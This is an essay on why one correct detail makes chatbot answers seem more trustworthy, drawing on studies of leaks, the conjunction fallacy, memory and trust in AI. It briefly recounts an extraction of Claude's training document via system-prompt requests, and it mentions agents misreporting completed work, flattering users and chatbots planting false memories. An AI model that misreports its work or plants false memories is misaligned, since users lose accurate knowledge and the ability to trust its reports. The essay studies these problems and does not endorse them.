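| Chance of a leak | Likelihood ratio | Answer is grounded | Unchecked claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 87% | 82% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 65% | 69% |
| Certain | 1 | 50% | 60% |

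Even a small chance of a leak greatly weakens the evidence, and a more striking detail barely helps. Suppose an ungrounded answer would include the accordions by luck only once in 10,000 tries. With no chance of a leak, the likelihood ratio would be 9,000. With a 10% chance of a leak, it is just under 10, because nearly all the hits from ungrounded answers now come from leaks, and a leaked detail is no harder to repeat when it is rare. So the more striking a correct detail is, the less luck can explain it, and the more Anna should wonder whether she or someone else supplied it.

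Excess trust can also be greater than 27 points. The example assumes that 30% of an ungrounded answer's claims are right, which may be fair for easy guesses such as a degree from the nearest university. But hardly anyone has paid a fine for falsifying a safety inspection, so an invented claim that someone did would almost never be true. If the chance of such a claim being true in an ungrounded answer is zero, Anna should start at 45%, and an unnoticed leak takes her to 85%. She then trusts the claim that could harm Reyle most by 40 points too much.

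The same problem arises with human sources. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) argue that models in which a source's perceived reliability rises after a correct claim and falls after an incorrect one go wrong when the source is biased. A politician who has repeatedly defended her party's disastrous policies might now praise one that succeeded. She is right this time, but she would have praised the policy whether it worked or not, so the likelihood ratio is again 1 and her being right is no sign that she knows anything about the policy.

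Leaked details have done serious harm in criminal trials. Garrett (2015), in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, studied 66 people in the United States who falsely confessed to crimes and were later cleared by DNA tests. In 62 of the cases, the confession contained details that supposedly only the culprit or the investigators could have known. Since the suspects were innocent, they must have got the details from somewhere else, and Garrett thinks police most likely disclosed them during long interrogations, sometimes without meaning to. Detectives denied doing so in 13 of 14 recent cases that went to trial. One defendant, Ted Bradford, testified that he got the detail from the detectives.

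A juror who thinks that only the murderer could know about the weapon reasons as Anna does. If nobody told the suspect, the detail is very strong evidence of guilt, but if the police told him, it is almost no evidence. Courts gave these confessions so much weight that they convicted 19 of the 66 people even though DNA tests had already excluded them. The figure of 62 in 66 is not the rate for false confessions in general, because everyone in the study had been convicted, and a confession without convincing details may be less likely to lead to a conviction. One of Garrett's remedies is to record whole interrogations so that a court can find out who mentioned each fact first, which Anna can check in her own case by scrolling up.

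### Counting the other guesses

Luck becomes a better explanation when a speaker has had many chances. Suppose a psychic makes twenty independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right. The chance of at least one hit is about 64%. Someone with real information would almost certainly get at least one right as well, so at least one hit has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If a chatbot's answer had contained twenty such guesses, this would raise the probability that an unchecked claim is true from 60% to about 67%, not 87%.

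The full record is far more informative than the hit alone. An ungrounded answer would produce exactly one hit and nineteen misses about 38% of the time. A grounded answer, which gets each detail right 90% of the time, would do so about twice in a quintillion tries. Counting the misses all but rules out a grounded answer and lowers the probability that an unchecked claim is true to 30%.

This explanation fits Anna less well than it fits a psychic's client. She knew only one fact about Reyle, so only one detail could have impressed her, and she has not ignored any misses. If the detail about accordions misleads her, the reason is more likely a leak than a run of guesses.

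However, the guesses can also be spread over many users, so luck could explain even the correct details about Holmen. A user who gets such a detail has good reason to be impressed, because it was in the one answer she asked for, but a journalist who hears only her story learns very little about the system. The scheme for choosing economists has the same weakness, because an economist who accepted every fringe theory of the day would pass the test. An investor should therefore also ask what else the economist believed.

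### When claims in one answer have different sources

The worked example assumes that a whole answer is either grounded or ungrounded, which is why a correct hobby can support a claim about a fine. The assumption is reasonable if the system copied everything from one biography, but a chatbot may take the hobby from an accordion club's website, guess the university and make up the fine. Even if the club's website is accurate, it may not mention safety inspections.

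If the two claims have entirely separate sources, learning that one is right gives no evidence about the other, and the probability that the claim about the fine is right stays at 60% even though the detail did not leak. If there is a 50% chance that they share a source, that probability rises to about 73%, halfway between 60% and 87%. Anna would need to know how often the claims in an answer like hers are right or wrong together. Fan and colleagues found that a model's consistency varied from claim to claim within a single biography, which suggests that they often aren't, although the test did not measure whether the claims were true.

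The fact that two details are about the same subject is only weak evidence that they came from the same source. GPT-4o correctly named the university where Kalai took his doctorate but made up the title of his dissertation, even though the two facts would normally appear on the same page. If a chatbot links to a long newspaper profile of Reyle that mentions the accordions, Anna can check whether it also mentions the fine, and she no longer needs the accordions as evidence.

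A leaked detail supports another claim to the extent that the same source could have supplied both. If the system memorised a newspaper article about Reyle, which Anna may overlook as a source, the detail gives some support to the claim about the fine, because the article could have mentioned that too. The detail gives no such support if it came from Anna's own message about accordions, which could not have mentioned the fine.

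### Why a detailed story is less likely to be true

A correct detail can make each of the other claims more probable, but every added claim still makes the answer as a whole less probable. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two things cannot both be true more often than either one is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

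One objection is that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 people rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9, a task that gave them no reason to read the shorter statement that way. Of these, 82% still rated the longer statement as more probable. The researchers' explanation is that people judge how well a description fits the person instead of how probable it is. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it makes the description fit her better.

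Adding a reason can make an accusation more convincing in the same way. Students read about Mr P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked the finding that he had killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. In another group, whose list said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction. The version with the motive is less probable, because he could have killed an employee for another reason, such as revenge.

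Experts made the same kind of error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

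The conjunction fallacy is more common when the details seem to belong together. In one problem, students compared the chance that a man had had a heart attack with the chance that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% wrongly judged the second more likely. When the age was that of a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. In Anna's answer, the false details about the profession, the bridges and the safety inspection fit together as a story about an engineer. The accordions have no such link to the fine. They might persuade Anna that the system is well informed, but the conjunction fallacy better explains why the false details could persuade her, or Ben, without the accordions.

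Tversky and Kahneman noted that an attorney who fills gaps in a case with guesses may make it more coherent, "although such additions can only lower probability". This is true of guesses, but hearing more detail shouldn't always make a listener more doubtful. If a witness describes a room that she could have seen only by being there, the description is evidence that she was there. The strength of such evidence depends on how easily someone who wasn't there could have produced the same description.

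### The document in Claude Opus 4.5

Ignoring good evidence can be as large a mistake as trusting bad evidence. If the accordions did not leak and the claims share a source, a reader who dismisses the accordions as luck will have only 60% confidence in the other claims when 87% is warranted. Something like this could have happened in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss tried to get the new model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer puts at the start of a conversation. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections of these instructions, but this time the output sometimes included a section labelled "soul_overview" that seemed unusually specific. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only change was one missing parenthesis. He eventually obtained a document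 of about 14,000 tokens on Anthropic's mission and the values it wanted Claude to have.

Ten matching responses are weaker evidence than ten independent sources, because they all came from the same model. Fan and colleagues' model also gave much the same false biography when they asked again. But a model that is making something up usually varies the wording, so a nearly word-for-word match in a long text is much more probable if the model has memorised it. The exception is a model set to always choose the most likely token, which will repeat an invention just as exactly.

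Willison saw the document but waited to report it until someone could confirm it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it on 2 December 2025. She wrote that it was "based on a real document" that the company had trained Claude on, and that staff had come to call it the "soul doc". So the odd label in the output, which might have looked invented, was close to a real name that outsiders had no obvious way of knowing.

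Anthropic published a fuller version the following month. Two employees who shared Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* wrote that it contained almost all of the earlier document's content and was more than twice as long. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the new text at over 35,000 tokens. He also noted that the document Weiss found had not been in the system prompt and seemed to have entered the model during training. In the terms used for Anna's answer, it had leaked through memorised text. Because nearly the whole document came by that one route, the specific parts were good evidence for the rest.

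This is only one case, and it became well known because the document turned out to be real. Many other outputs of this kind are invented, as Weiss's own experience shows. Askell warned that the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were "pretty faithful". Her confirmation made it reasonable to believe that the document existed and to trust its general content, but anyone who wanted to quote it exactly still had to wait for the official text.

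## Whether people remember hits better than misses

A psychic's client who hears one hit and nineteen misses has no good reason to be impressed, but she can only realize that if she remembers the misses. Critics of psychics often assume that clients forget them. Marks (1986), in *Investigating the Paranormal Part II*, divided this assumption into two claims: people notice and remember odd coincidences, and they don't notice when nothing matches.

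Marks's example was the writer Arthur Koestler, who had collected more than 40 striking coincidences. If a person can recall 100 events from a day, those events form 4,950 pairs. For 1,000 acquaintances over ten years, that makes about 18 billion pairs, any of which might have matched. Forty matches among that many are unremarkable, but nobody counts the pairs that didn't match.

The calculation shows why overlooking misses would matter, but it doesn't show that people overlook them. Roe's overview of cold reading reported little evidence that clients remember hits better than misses. Experiments on memory suggest that whether people remember hits better depends on whether they notice the misses.

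### One-sided and two-sided events

Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, ran four experiments on memory for events that confirm or contradict an expectation. People remembered confirming events better than contradicting ones if they did not know when the events were likely to happen. If they did know, they remembered the two kinds more evenly.

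Suppose a psychic tells a client that an old friend will get in touch. If a friend phones in March, the client remembers the prediction. If nobody phones, she may never think of it again, because the prediction didn't set a day by which the friend had to call. This is a one-sided event, meaning one that people notice only if it confirms the expectation. If the psychic instead says that the friend will phone on Saturday evening, the client waits for the call and notices if it doesn't come. This is a two-sided event, which people notice whichever way it turns out.

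The fourth experiment also measured how long people spent processing each event. Without a known time, they spent longer on the confirming events and remembered more of them. Both differences were smaller when the time was known. The bias therefore seems to begin with attention, before any forgetting occurs.

People can seem to forget misses that they never counted as misses. The client whose friend never phoned has not found the prediction wrong, so she does not count it as a miss, and her record of the psychic will look too good even if her memory is perfect.

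### Memory for surprises

People may remember a contradiction especially well once they have noticed it. *The reciprocal relationship between episodic memory and future thinking* (Patel, McCurdy and colleagues, 2022) cites several meta-analyses showing that people generally remember information about a person better when it conflicts with what they already know. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as reliable might remember a glaring error for the same reason.

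Patel and colleagues' own experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In it, 23 students learned about 16 people, each with one strong trait, such as being outgoing. The students predicted which of two things each person would do, then saw what the person did, which fitted the trait half the time. Later, they saw the same two options again and had to pick the one that had happened. They were right 89% of the time when the behaviour fitted the trait and 69% when it did not.

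Guessing could produce this gap without any difference in memory. Suppose the students remembered 58% of both kinds of behaviour and guessed the rest, choosing the option that fitted the trait about three-quarters of the time. They would then score 89% and 69%. That rate of guessing is plausible because the students had chosen the fitting option in 83% of their original predictions.

In a second test, the students had to write down what each person had done, which is much harder to guess, and the researchers found no significant difference. That result isn't decisive either, because the researchers gave credit only for the exact wording, and the first test had just reminded the students of both options.

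In *Predicting and remembering the behaviors of social targets*, Udeogu, Frankenstein and colleagues (2022) tried to make surprises matter more by having 32 students imagine themselves in each scene, for example at an art museum with the person. The students still did better on behaviour that fitted what they knew, but the test again offered two options, so guessing could explain this result too. Udeogu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Frankenstein and others, in which people were better at remembering behaviour that didn't fit a person if they had said at the time that they didn't expect it. This fits the idea that a miss is memorable only when people notice it.

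### Believers watching fake psychics

People can misremember a failure even when they were watching for it. In a 1980 study, W. H. Jones and D. Russell staged a demonstration of extrasensory perception (ESP) for believers and disbelievers in the paranormal. Some saw it succeed and others saw it fail. According to Wiseman and Morris's *Recalling pseudo-psychic demonstrations*, believers who saw it fail distorted their memories of it and often said that ESP had occurred. Disbelievers remembered the demonstration correctly, even when it seemed to support ESP.

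The demonstration had a definite time and result, so it should have been a two-sided event for everyone. Madey and Gilovich's distinction therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a strong belief may also change what people remember. But some believers who said that ESP had occurred may have been giving an opinion rather than recalling what happened, since a person can remember a series of wrong guesses accurately and still think they involved something psychic.

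Wiseman and Morris ran two experiments on what people remember about fake psychic feats. In the first, 37 students at Aberdeen University filled in a questionnaire about their belief in psychic powers and then watched a six-minute video. The experimenter told them that the man in it claimed to be psychic, but he was a magician. He identified cards without seeing their faces and made a fork bend and break by stroking it.

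The camera recorded everything needed to work out the tricks. For instance, the magician secretly added a weakened fork to the pile of cutlery before the demonstration. The students then rated statements about the video on a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". Some statements concerned clues to the method, such as whether the man had touched the cutlery beforehand. Others concerned irrelevant details, such as whether he had put the unbent cutlery back. Finally, the experimenter revealed that the man was a magician and gave the students a new set of statements.

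In the second experiment, 33 students in London and Edinburgh watched four tricks, two with cards and two with metal objects. They spent about five minutes writing down possible explanations before the first memory test. The researchers also added statements describing suspicious things that had not happened, to catch anyone who was guessing that there had been trickery.

The table shows the average scores for remembering clues. The maximum is 8, and a student who answered "cannot recall" every time would score 4.

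| Experiment and trick | Believers, before the reveal | Disbelievers, before the reveal | Believers, after the reveal | Disbelievers, after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fork | 3.89 | 5.26 | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| First, cards | 5.10 | 5.94 | 6.00 | 5.89 |
| Second, fork and key | 5.31 | 6.52 | 5.66 | 6.82 |
| Second, cards | 5.37 | 5.29 | 4.87 | 5.70 |

In the first experiment, disbelievers remembered significantly more clues for both tricks, but the gap disappeared once the students knew the man was a magician. Believers had apparently stored the clues but did not recall them while they thought the feats might be real. In the second experiment, disbelievers still did significantly better after the reveal. Wiseman and Morris suggest that during the five-minute delay, believers forgot details that had not seemed important to them.

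The evidence for this explanation is thin. The groups were small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests for the clues, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. For the card tricks in the second experiment, believers and disbelievers remembered the clues about equally well before the reveal, and disbelievers unexpectedly remembered more irrelevant details. The groups did not differ significantly on the trap statements, which suggests that disbelievers were not just guessing. But the first experiment had no trap statements, so its believers may have improved after the reveal by guessing that suspicious things had happened. Wiseman and Morris add that disbelievers may have been keener and sat closer to the screen.

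These experiments tested whether people remembered evidence that could have explained the magician's success. They did not compare memory for hits and misses, because he never missed. For Anna, the nearest equivalent is remembering that she mentioned the accordions to the chatbot herself. If believers in a chatbot are like believers in psychics, she might have that memory but not think of it until somebody suggested that the detail had leaked.

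### Errors that users never notice

Different uses of AI produce different mixtures of one-sided and two-sided events, though this is an inference from Madey and Gilovich's results, which did not involve AI. Whether AI-written code runs is a two-sided event, because the programmer tries it straight away and an error message is at least as noticeable as success. A chatbot's claim about the date of a medieval treaty is closer to a one-sided event if the user doesn't check it. She may recognise the date in a documentary months later and think that the chatbot was right, but if she never comes across the treaty again, nothing prompts her to think about the claim.

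A documentary could also give a different date, but people are often less likely to discover a fabrication by chance than a simple mistake. If Reyle had paid a fine, a colleague might mention it one day. He didn't, and a colleague is unlikely to mention that he has never been fined. True claims tend to come up again because other people also know about the things they describe, whereas Anna has nothing to come across when the event never happened.

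A user can overestimate a chatbot's accuracy without forgetting any of its errors if she is more likely to find out that a claim was true than that it was false. Suppose she reads 100 claims from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Over the next year, she comes across confirmation of 30% of the true claims but finds out about only 5% of the false ones. On average she notices 27 hits and half a miss, so the chatbot seems to be right 98% of the time. If it were right only 60% of the time, she would notice 18 hits and two misses, and it would still seem to be right 90% of the time. A difference of 30 percentage points in accuracy would look to her like a difference of about 8.

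Not every program error is two-sided, either. A program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong tax. The same is true of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. One Reddit user complained that an agent had reported updating 15 files, but that one of them later turned out not to have been updated.

### What users remember about AI failures

A limited search found no study comparing how well people remember an AI system's correct answers with how well they remember its errors. The closest, *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), covers only failures. The researchers used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail users, such as ignoring an instruction or continuing to run without making progress, and then surveyed 73 experienced agent users.

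Before seeing any examples, each participant described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five types and said whether they had experienced them. At least one person had experienced each type, but how often people described a type from memory was unrelated to how many recognised it from the scenarios (a correlation of −0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

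Mittal and colleagues conclude that unaided memory is a poor guide to how common failures are. That seems right, but participants may still have remembered the failures they left out. They had to describe only one, and they probably chose something more annoying than flattery. With 36 usable accounts spread over 23 types, a few different choices could also have changed the ranking considerably. The survey didn't ask about an agent's successes, which participants might describe just as incompletely.

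The survey is better evidence of which failures people notice. Participants thought the most serious types of failure were also the hardest to notice. The types they rated as easier to notice also tended to be the ones more of them reported experiencing, with a correlation of 0.46. This may be because easily noticed failures are more common. But people can report only the failures they know about, so hidden ones may be more common than the survey suggests. For example, only one participant in 14 knew of an agent exposing private information, but an agent could do that without its user finding out.

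If users overlook many errors, their opinion of a system will depend on how visible its errors are as well as how frequent they are. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that an assistant's record made little difference to students who never learned the right answers, and so never found out which of the assistant's answers were wrong.

### False memories after talking to a chatbot

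An unnoticed error can also become a false memory. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot mixes misinformation into an otherwise accurate discussion. In the study, 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, they were split into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. The other four either read an accurate summary of the article, read a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading chatbot. GPT-4o produced the summaries and conversations, and the misleading versions combined true points from the article with false ones.

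Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article, ten about real points and five about the misinformation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest real points. The researchers report that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, writes that this increase was too small to rule out chance.

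The experiment shows that after a partly accurate conversation, people can believe they read something they did not. The participants had read the real article only minutes earlier, so they had a better chance of catching the errors than Anna, who had no other source. But they weren't completely fooled. Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their memories than any other group, perhaps because some of what it told them conflicted with what they had read.

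The experiment does not show that people remember an AI system's hits and forget its misses. Nobody told the participants which of the chatbot's statements were false, and the questions were about the article, not about how often the chatbot had been right. It also does not show that the true statements made the false ones more believable, because no participants heard the same false statements without the true ones. The misleading summary also mixed true and false points, so the chatbot's stronger effect may have come from the conversation itself.

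A false memory could also improve a user's opinion of the chatbot that caused it. If she wrongly remembers reading the chatbot's claim in a newspaper, the newspaper seems to confirm the claim, and she counts it as a hit even though it is false. The experiment did not test this, since participants were not asked afterwards how much they trusted the chatbot.

Participants in *Slip Through the Chat* answered the questions straight away, but an earlier study by the same MIT Media Lab group, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included a follow-up a week later. In that study, 200 people watched a video of a crime, and most then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a chatbot based on a language model formed over three times as many false memories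 as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey.

The chatbot sometimes confirmed the mistakes it had prompted. In one conversation it agreed that the robbers had arrived by car and explained why this was important, although they had walked. A week later, people who had talked to the chatbot had as many false memories as before, and they were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own false memories. Someone who still remembers the car has no reason to count it as the chatbot's mistake.

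## Whether one impressive success raises trust in other answers

The detail about the accordions can mislead Anna about the fine only if it affects how much she believes other claims. Researchers have studied this effect by showing people how an AI system did on one exam-style question and asking how they expect it to do on another. In one set of experiments, success on a hard problem raised expectations considerably, but in another study most answers had no effect on them.

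### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can almost always do long division. People can therefore learn a lot about a person's ability from one success on a hard task or one failure on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI systems in the same way, assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system. They call this human projection.

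One of the two parts of their model is that a solver has a single level of ability in a subject, which affects the chance of success on every problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong solver gets 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 90% and 20%. A success on a hard problem is then 3.5 times as likely to come from the strong solver as from the weak one (a likelihood ratio of 3.5), but a success on an easy problem is only slightly more likely to come from the strong solver. A failure on an easy problem is five times as likely to come from the weak solver, while a failure on a hard problem is less than three times as likely.

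The other part is the projection itself, in which people estimate how hard a problem is for the AI by taking a weighted average of how hard it is for humans and how hard it really is for the AI. The weight on human difficulty is the degree of projection, which runs from 0, where people consider only the real difficulty for the AI, to 1, where they consider only the difficulty for humans.

Projection misleads people when the problems that are hard for an AI aren't the ones that are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux found such a case in 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They gave the problems to adults online to measure how hard each one was for people. The adults averaged 67% correct. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and its failure rate was about the same, roughly a fifth, at every level of human difficulty.

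The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved various problems, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person had. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average prediction, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Predictions about humans fell more steeply than those about ChatGPT, from 85% to 30%. This could mean that people only partly assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for ChatGPT. However, among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, predictions about humans fell about as gently as those about ChatGPT. People may instead have thought of ChatGPT as they would a person who is very good at mathematics.

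To test whether one success raises expectations on other problems, the researchers asked participants to predict the result on one very hard problem, showed them the result on a different problem, and asked for the prediction again. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on a typical hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. For human solvers, the difference was about 16 points. Difficulty mattered less after failures. Failing an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

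This is good evidence that an impressive success affects people's expectations of other answers more than an ordinary success does. But people always made predictions about a hard problem, which was also more similar to a hard success than to an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this similarity may help explain why difficulty mattered more after successes than after failures. The experiment therefore cannot show how much a hard success raises expectations about easy questions.

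### Learning from 60 choices

People might stop projecting once they have seen enough of an AI's results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems from the same collection, chosen to give these success rates:

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems (mostly grade school) | 78% | 66% |
| Hard problems (mostly high school) | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. According to the model, someone who projects fully can never settle on this policy. When they see the AI beat humans on hard problems, they think it has more ability and so expect it to beat humans on easy problems too. They end up using the AI for everything or for nothing.

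Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, half of them on easy problems, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. For 59 people, the AI was "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and appeared to type its answers. For another 58, it was a plainly presented "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group over-adopted the AI by using it for both kinds of problem, and 55% chose the best policy. In the black-box group, 15% over-adopted the AI and 73% chose the best policy.

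People who rated Morgan highly on one kind of problem tended to rate it highly on the other, whereas people's ratings of the black box on the two kinds of problem were unrelated by the end. Trust therefore seems to have spread more from one kind of problem to the other for Morgan than for the black box, even though the two had the same success rates.

Over-adoption lowered the expected score only slightly, from 14.4 right answers out of 20 under the best policy to about 13.2 if participants used the AI for everything. They therefore had only a weak incentive to notice the difference. In an earlier version with 309 people, there was also less over-adoption of the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. The researchers suspected that some participants had misjudged which problems humans found hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later version.

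### Errors a person would not make

Human projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that staff have checked, so when it fails, it often gives a sound answer to a different question.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half the participants saw errors that a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable wrong answer explained where to install a car seat, and the stranger one discussed baby food. Other parents had rated the paired answers about equally useless.

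People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after unreasonable errors than after reasonable-looking ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable-looking errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used it. That is only about 15 people against 6, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

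Both groups judged the same chatbot and had seen the same number of failures. A plausible error seems to reduce trust in a system less than an absurd one, even when both answers are useless. If the chatbot told Anna that Reyle was a civil engineer and she found out he wasn't, she might think it was an understandable mistake. She would probably dismiss the whole answer if it had called him a Roman emperor. Yet either error would show that the stated profession did not come from a reliable source.

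### Most answers change nothing

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, looked at a much wider range of questions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and asked again. They measured spread as the second estimate minus the first, so someone who moved from 60% to 75% scored 15 points.

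The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logical puzzles. In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change participants' beliefs. The researchers then trained a program to find pairs that would, and used it to select many of the pairs in the main survey. The resulting 18,972 judgements therefore vary much more than judgements of random pairs would. Some participants may also have left their estimate unchanged because that was easiest.

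The program's predictions show when people expect success or failure to carry over from one question to another. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom probably wouldn't change beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would affect beliefs about advanced chemistry more than a right answer, which would have little effect. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's model, in which failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability.

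Across 10,000 random pairs, the program estimated that the average chance of a change in belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both estimates may be too high because the program was trained on pairs chosen to produce changes, but the comparison suggests that wrong answers change other beliefs more often than right ones do. If so, the correct answer Anna received would be less likely to affect her other beliefs than a wrong answer she recognised as wrong.

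### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues also argued that a more capable model can produce worse results if people misjudge where to use it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may use it for all calculus and get many answers wrong, while a user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets none wrong.

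The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by using their program to predict people's beliefs and comparing those predictions with the models' answers. A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. Wrong answers counted more heavily for more cautious users. The table shows the scores of three of the models for users who would rely on a model only above a given level of confidence. A perfect score is 1.

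| Model | Above 50% | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and 90% but the worst at 99%, where mistakes are penalized most. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence. However, the reversal is very small and appears only for extremely cautious users. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. For all eight models, the program predicted that people would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, in the model's answers to those questions. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's errors were about as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models.

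Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football match, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also answered a question about an economic quantity correctly but got a simple arithmetic problem wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Today's best models would solve most of these problems, as well as most of Dreyfuss and Raux's. People may still judge newer systems by human standards, but how much harm this does depends on how uneven those systems' performance is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its reliability varies between tasks in ways users can't detect. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people badly misjudge how AI performance carries over between tasks, because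 AI systems lack some of the abilities that underlie human performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites evidence that people's predictions of AI performance become less reliable as systems become more capable, and that for GPT-4 they were barely better than chance.

### Why trust spreads in some cases and not others

The two sets of results are compatible if people carry trust between questions that seem to need the same ability. Dreyfuss and Raux's problems were all school mathematics, where success on one problem helps predict success on the next, at least for humans. Vafa and colleagues' random pairs often combined largely unrelated subjects. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly point out that people probably see ability in mathematics as closer to ability in physics than to ability in literature. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*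 (2025) cites both studies as evidence that people generalise about language models as if they were human.

A newer study suggests that people also carry some trust in an AI from one task to an unrelated one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated AI on checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, and the order of the tasks varied. Participants did ten trials of each, saw the right answer after every trial, and estimated the AI's accuracy throughout.

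People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next task with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Two people whose estimates differed by 50 points at the end of the grammar task would therefore start the travel task about 15 to 20 points apart, even though neither had yet seen the AI plan a trip.

Part of this link may reflect personality, since people who generally trusted machines more gave higher starting estimates on every task. But personality cannot explain all of it, because the researchers set the AI's accuracy on the previous task, and that accuracy also predicted the next starting estimate when they left participants' beliefs out of the analysis. Trust in the AI therefore depended partly on how well it had done on a different task.

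Biswas and colleagues treat judging the AI afresh on each task as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because participants could not know that the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next. Many real systems that do well on one task also do well on others, and with those it is reasonable to carry over some trust. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly decline to call human projection an error, because a user who knows little about a system needs a starting point, and human performance is a natural one.

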